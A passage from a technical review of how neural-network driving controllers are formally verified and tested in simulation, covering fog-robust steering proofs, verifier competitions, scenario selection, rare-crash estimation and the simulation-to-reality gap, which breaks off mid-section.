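Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN to check steering in poor visibility. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with four end-to-end networks that turn a front camera image into a steering command. An ordinary controller held the car at 8.9 m/s (20 mph). Two of the networks drove a highway loop, and two drove an urban arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, one network was trained on clear images only and the other on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The team kept them small to limit the computation needed for verification, and trained them to imitate larger networks.

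To define the set of images, the team rendered each view twice from exactly the same camera position, once clear and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier now handles one unknown number, the strength s, instead of thousands of separate pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces, bounds the steering on each, and keeps the worst result. The team had first tried a physical formula for fog, which produced images much like the simulator's fog but changed the networks' outputs far more.

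The limit on steering comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car can drift 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to either side. If the steering is wrong by a small angle e (in radians) for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts by:

drift = v² · T² · e / (2L)

With a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the car's 0.668-metre margin.

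Ghalan and colleagues compare this limit with the average change in steering along the lap, because a jerk to the left followed by one to the right hardly moves the car. When they used the worst single image, networks that drove well failed the test. On the arterial road, they check 133 positions and let the fog's strength vary between them. The network passes only if no combination of strengths takes the average over the limit. Ten strengths at each position would make 10¹³³ combinations, but the calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), about as long as simulating the drive for one condition.

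The team also drove three laps with each network in each condition:

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane; proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Highway, mixed | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
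| Arterial, mixed | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; proved |

All four networks stayed in lane in clear weather, but the proof is trivial there because the calculation measures every change relative to the clear image. In the other 12 cases, which are informative, the proof results match the driving results 10 times.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The team verified the networks trained on mixed conditions only after those networks could stay in lane in every condition, so six of the 12 driving results were certain to be passes. Simply predicting that each network would pass in the conditions it was trained on and fail in all others would have been right in 11 of the 12 cases.

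### Failures at strengths nobody drove

The calculation can show more than a pass or a fail because it covers the strengths between the clear image and the full disturbance. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering error is 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 0.37 times the limit in full low sun, so the network would have passed a check done only at full strength. The error peaks at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at strength 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit in low sun at strength 0.60, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases.

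The driving results don't confirm this, because the team calculated the errors at intermediate strengths but did not drive at those strengths. The car left its lane on laps at full strength, where the calculated error is well within the limit. The calculation and the laps therefore led to the same verdict for different reasons, and the calculation does not explain why the car left the lane. Perhaps the car drifted a little, the camera then recorded views that were not in the verified set, and the errors grew from there. The clear-trained network also left its lane in low sun on the highway, although its calculated error is within the limit at each individual strength. The team plans to test the calculated result directly by driving at the intermediate strengths.

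### Why two good drivers failed the proof

The mixed-trained network on the arterial road stayed in lane in fog and at night, but the verifier did not approve it in either condition. The team found combinations of strengths, with one strength per position, that push the network's average steering to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Those combinations belong to the set, so no sound verifier could approve the network in either condition.

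On a simulated lap the fog has the same strength everywhere, and no single strength takes this network over the limit. The claim to be proved also covers fog whose strength varies between positions, and that broader claim is false. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in just the pattern that pushes the steering the same way at all 133 positions. An engineer could reasonably choose a smaller set of fog conditions, in which the strength changes only gradually along the road.

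### How much the steering study supports

The results depend on T, the time for which a steering error lasts. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway laps and reused it on the arterial road, so only the six arterial cases test it on data it was not fitted to, and four of them agree. The highway verdicts hold over a wide range of T, but some of the arterial findings are more sensitive to it. With T = 1.5 seconds, which the team cites as a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the steering limit would be 52% higher. The fog failure at strength 0.41 and the two combinations that justify the refusals would then disappear, but the low-sun failure would remain.

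A blended image may not match any real weather. A half-strength blend of clear and foggy images shows a distant car at half its normal contrast, but in real fog of half the density the car may still be almost invisible. A developer therefore can't tell from a failure at strength 0.41 what density of fog to worry about. Blending a clear day with a night lit by headlights doesn't produce dusk either.

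The proof also doesn't establish how well the network steers in clear weather, since it covers only the change from clear-weather steering. The driving task was easy, with no cut-ins or braking decisions. At 25 m/s, the same formula with the same T would allow a steering error of only about 0.11 degrees. Every image came from a simulator, and real cameras may produce images outside the verified set.

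### Adding a model of the camera

A steering error changes the car's position, which changes the next image. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) observed that a network's robustness on single images does not show how it will behave over many such steps. They studied an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera, and searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make it fail. This kind of search can find failures but can't prove that there are none.

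Katz and colleagues produced a proof for the same task, known as TaxiNet after its perception network. A camera on the wing records the runway, the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple formula uses these estimates to set the steering. The team trained a second network, the generator, to draw the camera's view of the runway from any given position and heading. Two further inputs vary details such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They then joined the generator to the controller to form a single network that maps the aircraft's position and heading to its steering angle. The proof covers all the images the generator can draw, so engineers don't have to define a runway in pixels.

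The proof works as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat, and check whether it could ever reach a cell beyond the edge of the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if it points roughly straight ahead. They also proved that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The images measured only 8 by 16 pixels, and the aircraft moved at 5 m/s.

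The guarantee depends on how accurately the generator reproduces real images. The team measured how closely it could reproduce each of its 10,000 training images, and in the worst match the angle of the runway's edge was slightly wrong. They also had to narrow the range of the two extra inputs, because the generator produced faulty images at the extremes. The proof does not cover a snow-covered runway, because the generator has never learnt to produce one.

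Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this approach to a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of the 10,000 cells of starting states undecided. Their procedure first looks for failures by simulating many starts in each cell. For the remaining cells, it calculates forwards from the starting states and backwards from the unsafe states, and tries to show that the two resulting sets never meet. With grey images, it decided every cell, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found at least one failing start in each of the other 3,464, although in some of those the car may simply start too close to the obstacle to stop.

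For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues built a generator with about 29,000 parameters, down from 3.86 million in the earlier one. It reproduces new simulator images more faithfully, and its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. The procedure decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and most of the rest were still queued for analysis. But the team trained the generator entirely on simulated images, and no proof shows that its images match those from a real camera.

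The same study found that the network that was easier to verify was less accurate. In about ten hours of GPU time, the procedure verified 120 cells with a simple perception network, but only ten with a larger one that uses attention, a technique for relating distant parts of an image. The larger network misjudged distances by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 metres for the simple one.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

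Teams compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This result is impressive, but the participants propose and select the problems themselves, and many are small.

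The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems set for it change only a single pixel. The problems closest to driving are much simplified. The object detector is a cut-down version of the widely used YOLO design and processes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Two networks that use attention classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and their problems let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range. Some problems about indoor robots let the camera move only a hundredth of a millimetre. One group of problems resembles the cut-in. A generator network draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and the verifier has to show that a second network estimates that distance within a tolerance.

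Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition report classifies 57% of small test photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35% of them when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. Across six networks trained this way, the verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 problems.

Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the calculated bounds. This allowed them to complete a proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. They also found that the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory in complete verification, so splitting the weights saves only a limited amount. Better mathematics also helps. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable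 Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit the total size of a disturbance instead of the change in each pixel. They report gains of 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods in the share of images for which they can prove a correct result, but they tested only five networks, all for small images.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, and a false proof could lead a car developer to stop looking for a fault. Ladner and colleagues checked the competition's results and counted one from the winner that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

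### What end-to-end driving does to the argument

Engineers can verify perception and planning separately in a modular car, but an end-to-end network may never calculate the gap to another vehicle, so there is nowhere inside it to apply a rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The safety argument must therefore cover the whole process from camera pixels to braking. Ghalan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with safety standards, which assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail. They consider the best-performing end-to-end networks the least suited to such lists.

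For the cut-in, it is easy to specify that the output must be braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second. Specifying the input is much harder, because it must include every series of images in which a car moves into the lane 20 metres ahead, in any colour, shape and light. A generative model could produce some of these images, but the proof would not cover any kind of vehicle that the model had not learnt to generate.

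Developers could instead place a separate checker after the end-to-end network. The verifier that Pek and Althoff tested on a BMW suits this role because it works with any planner. However, it needs a list of surrounding objects, so a developer who chose an end-to-end design to avoid a separate perception module would have to build one anyway and then show that it works.

Some end-to-end designs do produce an intermediate list of objects, which engineers can check. Manas and colleagues describe a method that turns logical rules into arithmetic and attaches them to a perception network, so that interval bounds pass through both. An engineer can then test whether a small change in the image could alter the rules' conclusion. The method gives up some precision for speed, and it still starts from one image and slightly altered versions of it.

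Developers could also train a small network to imitate a large one, as Ghalan and colleagues did. The proof would then apply only to the small network, so developers would have to put that one in the car, even if the large one drives better.

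## Simulated driving: choosing scenarios and estimating rare crashes

A simulator can run the complete driving software in a closed loop with artificial traffic, even if that software is an end-to-end network too large for any verifier. The engineer only has to produce inputs one at a time, without defining every possible input mathematically. But each run tests only one case and proves nothing about any other, so the value of a million runs depends on how the engineer chose the cases.

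Engineers choose simulated scenarios either to find failures they can fix or to estimate how often failures would happen on the road. People often confuse these two purposes. A good search for failures might produce a crash in nine runs out of ten with software that would crash in one real cut-in out of a million. A crash found this way shows that a fault exists, but not how often it would cause crashes on the road.

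### From a sentence to a test case

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range, and sometimes a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives each variable a single value. With illustrative ranges, the cut-in looks like this:

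| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight, dry motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the automated car |
| Logical | Automated car at 20 to 36 m/s; other car at 10 to 30 m/s, and always slower; gap of 5 to 100 metres; lane change lasting 2 to 8 seconds |
| Concrete | 25 m/s; 15 m/s; 20 metres; 3 seconds |

Experts need descriptions in words to discuss hazards, developers need ranges of values to write technical requirements, and a simulator needs exact values. These levels are used in practice. For example, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system, based on a UN regulation.

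*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a concrete scenario becomes a test case when the engineer adds a criterion for passing. For the cut-in, "no contact" is not an adequate criterion. A car that stopped dead on the motorway whenever a car in the next lane drifted towards the lane marking would pass, and no car could pass if the other driver pulled in 20 metres ahead and immediately braked at 8 m/s². A better criterion would require the car to avoid every collision that firm braking after half a second could have prevented, and would limit unnecessary hard braking.

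A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so engineers have to choose which to simulate. Trying 20 values for each of the four variables above takes 160,000 runs. Adding six more variables to cover rain, road curvature and the car behind raises that to about 10 trillion.

### Ranges taken from recorded traffic

A two-part study from the University of Michigan, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), bases a cut-in test on recorded driving. Part I, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, presents the method, and Part II reports the results. The team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic and described each by the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move across.

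For each combination, they calculated the least braking that would avoid a collision. If the car reacts instantly at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 100 metres requires 0.5 m/s², a gap of 20 metres requires 2.5 m/s² and a gap of 5 metres requires 10 m/s². They then compared the required braking with how hard human drivers had braked in recorded cut-ins. A case is medium-risk if between 1% and 10% of those drivers braked at least that hard, and high-risk if fewer than 1% did. They left out trivial cases and those that needed harder braking than any recorded driver had managed.

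This produced 36 test cases, concentrated where the risk was high. The team ran each three times, because driving software does not always respond identically, and counted even one collision as a failure. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, on simulated city streets with a speed limit of 30 mph (13 m/s). It avoided a collision in all 36 cut-ins, but Liu and colleagues found that it over-reacted in 81% of them, which could cause a car behind to hit it. It passed the tests for only six of the 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases.

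The simulated cut-in is simpler than a real one because the other car keeps a constant speed and never reacts. The 36 passes therefore do not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes, which is the case that a car following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety fails to handle. Recordings also contain few dangerous events. A type of cut-in that happens once in 10,000 would appear about once among the 11,701 recorded, so the engineer has to estimate its frequency by extending a curve fitted to ordinary driving.

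### How much of the range the tests cover

Menzel and colleagues noted that engineers had systematic ways to pick representative values but no method for determining meaningful test coverage. A simple measure of coverage divides the range of gaps and closing speeds into boxes and calculates the share of boxes that contain at least one test. This measure gives equal weight to a box that drivers enter daily and one they enter once in a lifetime.

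Weighting each box by how often it occurs on the road causes a different problem. If one in 10,000 cut-ins is dangerous, a set of tests could cover 99.99% of real cut-ins and include none of the dangerous ones.

Liu and colleagues treat each passed test as evidence about similar scenarios. If the car copes with a gap of 20 metres, they assume that it will very probably cope with 21. A pass in a harder scenario counts as evidence for a narrower range of scenarios, so difficult regions need more tests. They use these assumptions to calculate how many tests the car must pass to reach their chosen confidence level of 95%.

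That figure depends on the assumption about neighbours. For the cut-in, they assumed rather than measured a zero probability of a hidden failure in the neighbourhood of a passed test. A planner that brakes at a gap of 20 metres but swerves at 19 could pass one test and crash in the next. A tester can look for such jumps by running extra cases near the points where the software switches manoeuvres, but a third party who tests the software without seeing inside it doesn't know where those points are.

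### Searching for failures

A scenario language lets an engineer describe a family of cases to search. In Scenic, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, a short program can specify that a slower car starts 5 to 40 metres ahead in the next lane and changes lane at a random moment. The software generates as many concrete scenarios as the engineer wants. Random generation finds common faults quickly, but finding rare ones requires a search guided by the results of earlier runs.

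Bayesian optimisation is one such search. The engineer runs a few cases and scores each for danger, for example by the smallest distance between the cars. A statistical model then predicts the score of every untested case and the uncertainty of each prediction. The engineer next runs a case that looks dangerous or has a very uncertain prediction, and updates the model with the result.

Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested Bayesian optimisation on a planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a straight road. They ran all 1,331 combinations of 11 values each for the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The planner failed in 108 of them, either because the car left the road or because it could not find a valid path. These two kinds of failure formed separate groups.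 The optimiser typically found an example of each in fewer than 100 runs. But with a greedy rule, which favours cases close to the worst one found so far, it missed one of the groups in seven of 20 trials, each limited to 150 runs.

The saving looks large because Awasthi and colleagues compare the search with running the full grid. The groups contain 52 and 56 cases, so a tester who picked 150 cases from the grid at random would miss one of the groups entirely less than 1% of the time. In a larger experiment with six variables, including wind and road grip, more than a third of the 19,800 combinations failed, so finding failures there doesn't require a clever search.

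Rarer failures make a better test, and *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway, and the simulator adds an error to the car's position as the truck perceives it. The typical lengthwise error is 1.4 metres at a distance of 20 metres. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with error sequences drawn at random from this error distribution, while a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of runs.

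They then used adaptive stress testing, which Julian and colleagues had applied to a taxiing aircraft. A learning program chooses the error at each moment. It loses points for unlikely errors, and many more if the run ends without a collision, especially if the vehicles never came close. After training, the program caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. It caused a collision in every run when the team made the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter.

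The team's second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, starts with 500 random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator to produce more like them, and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors were more varied and much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could, so Warner and colleagues attribute only five to the planner. Adaptive stress testing tended to produce variations on a single pattern, so an engineer who repaired the fault behind it might wrongly conclude that the planner had no others.

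The truck experiment shows why a search can't provide a crash rate. None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, so by the rule of three behind Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures, the rate is at most about 0.15% per cut-in, at 95% confidence. The 94.6% from stress testing is over 600 times that limit because it measures how well the program learnt to cause collisions. The 0.15% limit applies only to the assumed perception errors, and real ones may be larger or last longer.

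### The arithmetic of rare crashes

Suppose the automated car would crash in one cut-in out of a million, so p = 0.000001. An engineer who doesn't know this runs n simulated cut-ins, drawn as often as they occur on the road, and divides the number of crashes by n. The standard error of the result, as a fraction of p, is:

√((1 − p) / (n·p)) ≈ 1 / √(n·p)

For a standard error of 10%, n·p must be 100, so the engineer needs to see about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes the same point about recorded traffic, where the probability of a crash at any one moment is so small that even huge datasets give noisy estimates.

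Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a rare crash rate. The engineer draws dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road and gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of case x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the test, the weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated crash rate is the sum of the crash weights divided by the number of runs.

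Suppose all the crashes happen within the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, and the engineer draws only from those. Each of these cut-ins now appears 10,000 times as often as on the road, so 1% of the runs end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. The squared relative error is (1 − 0.01) / (0.01·n), where n is the number of runs, so a relative error of 10% requires 9,900 runs. Those runs produce about 99 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 99 × 1/10,000 / 9,900, again about one in a million.

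This result requires every crash case to have the same weight. If some have much larger weights than others, a few crashes dominate the sum and the estimate becomes unstable. The table shows what happens when the crashes are of two equally common types, for instance cars that cut in very close and trailers that perception misjudges:

| How often the engineer draws the crash cases | Runs for a 10% standard error | Estimate approaches |
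|---|---|---|
| As often as on the road | 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Both types 10,000 times as often | 9,900 | 1 in a million |
| One type 10,000 times as often, the other 100 times | about 505,000 | 1 in a million |
| One type 10,000 times as often, the other never | about 19,900 | 0.5 in a million |

The last row is the dangerous one because the estimate is half the true rate, yet its standard error looks excellent. The engineer calculates that error only from crashes that occurred in the test. To avoid bias, q(x) must be above zero for every case that could end in a crash on the road, but that isn't enough in practice. If the engineer draws the trailer cases only as often as they occur on the road, the chance of seeing even one trailer crash in 19,900 runs is about 1%. The rest of the time, the engineer gets the same low estimate and small standard error as in the last row.

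The weights also depend on p(x), the frequency on the road, which is least certain for the rarest cases. If very close cut-ins are three times as common as the fitted curve suggests, the estimate will be three times too low, and more runs won't correct it.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an alternative, subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the gap falls below 5 metres in 1 in 100 cut-ins, below 1 metre in 1 in 100 of those, and to zero in 1 in 100 of those. The engineer estimates each probability separately and multiplies them to get a crash probability of one in a million per cut-in. The same work criticises evaluations that report a failure rate without evidence that it reflects real-world outcomes, because they can lead developers to accept a bad system or reject a good one.

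*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives software updates as one reason why a failure rate may not stay constant. Efficient simulation also helps with this problem, because a team can repeat 9,900 runs after every update.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In real traffic, danger can develop over many seconds and involve several cars, so researchers can't simply list the dangerous cases and sample them more often. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to select when to create danger. The surrounding cars normally drive as people do in large recorded datasets. At the selected moments, the network raises the probability that one of them will make a risky move, such as a sudden cut-in. The simulator records the size of each increase so that it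 can weight any crash correctly.

Training is difficult because the network would spend nearly all its time on moments of driving that have no bearing on a crash. The team therefore removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, hence the name "dense". In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

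The network's reward depended on how precise the final estimate would be, not on how many crashes it caused. In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million natural runs, but in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs in the trained environment. The team wanted a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Reaching that precision with natural runs requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs. The trained environment needed an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the number of runs fell from 1.7 million to 1,800, a factor of about 940.

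To check the accuracy of the estimates, the researchers also ran 234 million natural tests. The weighted results from the trained environment matched the natural results on crash types, speed difference at impact and near misses. The environment also worked for a second simulated driving model without retraining. The speed-up is measured in test runs only and excludes the training, which used 500 processor cores.

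Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln running Autoware among virtual cars on a 4-kilometre motorway track and an urban track in Michigan. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban track, instead of more than 20 million. The widely quoted factor of 100,000 comes from these track tests, for which the team simplified the traffic model to keep the number of laps manageable. With the realistic traffic model, the factor was about 1,000 to 2,000.

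The car on the track received the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so the tests did not check whether its sensors would have detected them. The team varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, not the weather. They also found that when the network learned only from situations it had chosen itself, it could overlook a type of crash and never encounter it again, which made the system under test look safer than it was. They solved this by collecting the training data with a rule that tried a risky move 1% of the time at critical moments, whatever the network had learned.

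### From single cut-ins to whole journeys

Liu and colleagues used a similar method to estimate Autoware.Universe's crash rate in a simulated town with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. They made simulated drivers crash through human-like mistakes, such as briefly failing to notice a neighbouring car, and adjusted the frequency of each mistake until the mix of crashes resembled police records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but a model adjusted to match crash records should match them. Predicting crashes in a town whose records the team had not used would be a stronger test.

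Autoware.Universe crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce about 100 crashes, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a system as safe as a good human driver.

The method has a harder problem with such a system, because the simulator decides which moments are dangerous using a model of a human driver in place of the automated car. It makes risky moves more frequent only when that human model might crash. If an automated car fails where a person would cope, for example by braking for a shadow, those failures stay as rare in the test as on the road, like the trailer crashes above. Such failures may be important, since Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

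### World models as test generators

Traffic simulators represent vehicles as boxes moving along lanes, but an end-to-end driving network needs camera images. A world model is a neural network that generates the images a car's cameras would record next, given the recent images and the car's planned movement. The driving network responds to the new images, the world model generates the next ones, and the cycle repeats. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains that this is useful because replaying recorded video can't show how small errors build up once the car leaves the recorded path.

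In the cut-in, the world model has to keep the other car's size and position consistent in every camera as the automated car brakes. It also has to produce each set of images in time for the driving network's next decision. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports videos from seven cameras lasting up to 45 seconds, long enough for a cut-in, which takes a few seconds. The carmaker feeds such images to its own driving software. However, the reported scores on a public benchmark measure how closely the generated videos resemble real ones, not whether the software brakes as it would on a real road.

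World models can also create unusual scenes. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes GAIA-2, a world model trained on about 25 million video sequences from three countries, which lets a tester control individual road users. It also describes a system in which a language model turns a written request into paths for the other vehicles, so a tester could ask for a motorcyclist who cuts in from behind a lorry.

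A world model can generate a thousand motorcyclists, but importance sampling also requires knowing how often such a motorcyclist appears on a real motorway. One solution is to use a traffic simulator to move the vehicles and the world model only to draw the images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) combines a world model, a traffic simulator and a real driving network in this way. Frequencies can then come from recorded traffic, as long as the images are realistic enough for the driving network to behave as it would on the road.

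### Scenarios that nobody foresaw

A catalogue of scenarios contains only situations that somebody has observed or imagined, so a car can pass every test in it and still crash in a situation it omits. Menzel and colleagues, who proposed the three levels, believe it is impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles.

Liu and colleagues respond by simulating whole journeys in dense traffic instead of separate scenarios, so that unplanned combinations can arise. This revealed faults that nobody had written a test for. For example, Autoware.Universe stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers corrected the problem after the team reported it. Feng and colleagues' trained traffic similarly produced a crash in which three cars boxed in the automated car. But such a simulator can only recombine what its builders put into it. If they left out loose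 mattresses, one will never fall from a lorry, however many journeys are simulated. World models learn from video and may include things that nobody programmed, but they too are unreliable about things missing from their training data.

Another reply is to keep comparing the catalogue with new recordings. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how engineers can match events from a motorway test drive to existing logical scenarios and create a new one when none fits. This also lets them estimate how much is still missing, using a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 10,000 recorded events include 20 kinds that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or one in 500. The estimate assumes that future traffic will resemble the recordings,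 and it doesn't show whether the new kind will be harmless or deadly.

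## How far simulated results hold on real roads

Even a simulated scenario may end differently on a real road. This difference is called the reality gap. An automated car might avoid a slower car in simulation but hit it on the motorway, which would give testers false confidence. It might also crash in simulation but cope on the motorway, making the simulated crash a false alarm.

False confidence is the more dangerous error, because nobody looks for a fault in a test that the car has passed. False alarms mainly waste engineers' time, but they can also do harm indirectly. If a team makes its planner brake earlier to prevent a crash that only happens in simulation, the car may brake needlessly on the road.

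### Where simulation and reality differ

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, divide a test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. All six can cause trouble in the cut-in:

- Scenario (the road and the conditions): the simulated motorway is flat, but the real one slopes downhill and the car takes longer to stop.
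- Actors: the simulated driver holds 15 m/s after changing lane, but a real one may brake.
- Perception: the simulated sensors show the other car clearly, but spray hides the real one for half a second.
- Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position): the simulator supplies the exact position, but satellite positioning may be a metre or more out.
- Actuation (steering, brakes and the car's motion): the simulated brakes act at once, but real ones take time to build up pressure.
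- Control hardware: the software runs on a fast workstation in the laboratory, but on a smaller computer in the car. A participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, noted that neural networks may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise them for the vehicle.

Such a difference changes the outcome only in some cases. Suppose that in the simulated cut-in at 20 metres, the automated car brakes at 4 m/s² and misses the other car by 2.5 metres, as calculated earlier. If the real brakes act 0.3 seconds later, the gap shrinks by another 3 metres and the cars collide at about 2 m/s. With a starting gap of 40 metres, the same delay would not cause a collision. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for easy cut-ins but wrong about the close ones that a search for failures selects.

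### Adding real parts to a simulated test

Engineers can narrow the gap by replacing simulated components with real ones. The usual names for these tests indicate how far they have gone:

| Test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The car, its sensors, the road and the traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and a physical part, such as the car's control computer | The signals that reach this part, and usually everything else |
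| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole car, moving on a track or a test bench | The traffic, and usually the sensor data |
| Mixed reality | The car, its sensors and its surroundings | Selected objects, which a computer adds to the real sensor data |

A team can run thousands of software-in-the-loop tests at once. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal that the car's own computer is too slow, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests add real brakes and tyres. But a real car can run only one test at a time, in real time, and needs space to drive.

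Names such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" don't specify which of the six components were real, and an assessor needs to know that to judge what a test can show. The track tests by Feng and colleagues used real brakes and tyres but did not use the sensors to detect the virtual cars. Another vehicle-in-the-loop test might feed simulated images to the perception software.

### What researchers have measured

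Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues selected 235 peer-reviewed studies on the reality gap from 4,195 publications. In 76% of them, researchers tried to reduce the gap, for example by adding real equipment or generating more realistic camera images. The other 56 studies only measured it. Perception was the most common subject. No study focused mainly on localisation, although seven addressed it alongside other aspects of the gap.

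The studies used four main types of measure. Researchers compared sensor data or perception results in 107 studies, driving behaviour in 96, the vehicle's physical motion in 37 and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34. Only 61 studies used more than one type, and three used all four. A team may therefore show that its simulated images look more like real ones without checking whether the car then brakes differently. Only eight studies reported how often the system passed, failed or disengaged.

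The researchers' reference for comparison also limits what a study can show:

- In 55 studies, every part of the reference was real. In 50 of these, the team ran a physical vehicle or other equipment, and in the other five it used recordings.
- In 49 studies, the reference had real scenes and sensor data but no vehicle control. This is enough to compare images, but not to see how braking changes what the car senses next.
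- In 40 studies, there was no reference for any of these parts, and in 14 the reference was entirely simulated.

About one study in five compared its results with a fully real reference that included physical runs. Others used a real vehicle for part of the comparison. For instance, of the 136 studies whose method included actuation, 58 used a real vehicle as a reference. Carmakers may have made further comparisons without publishing them. Outsiders can seldom check the published comparisons, because 80% of the studies reported no public code, data or other material.

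### From 1,294 simulations to 23 runs on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) directly compared verdicts from simulation with those from real runs of a full-size car. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then walks on. Cases differ in when the pedestrian sets off, how far he walks before hesitating and how long he hesitates. A run is unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

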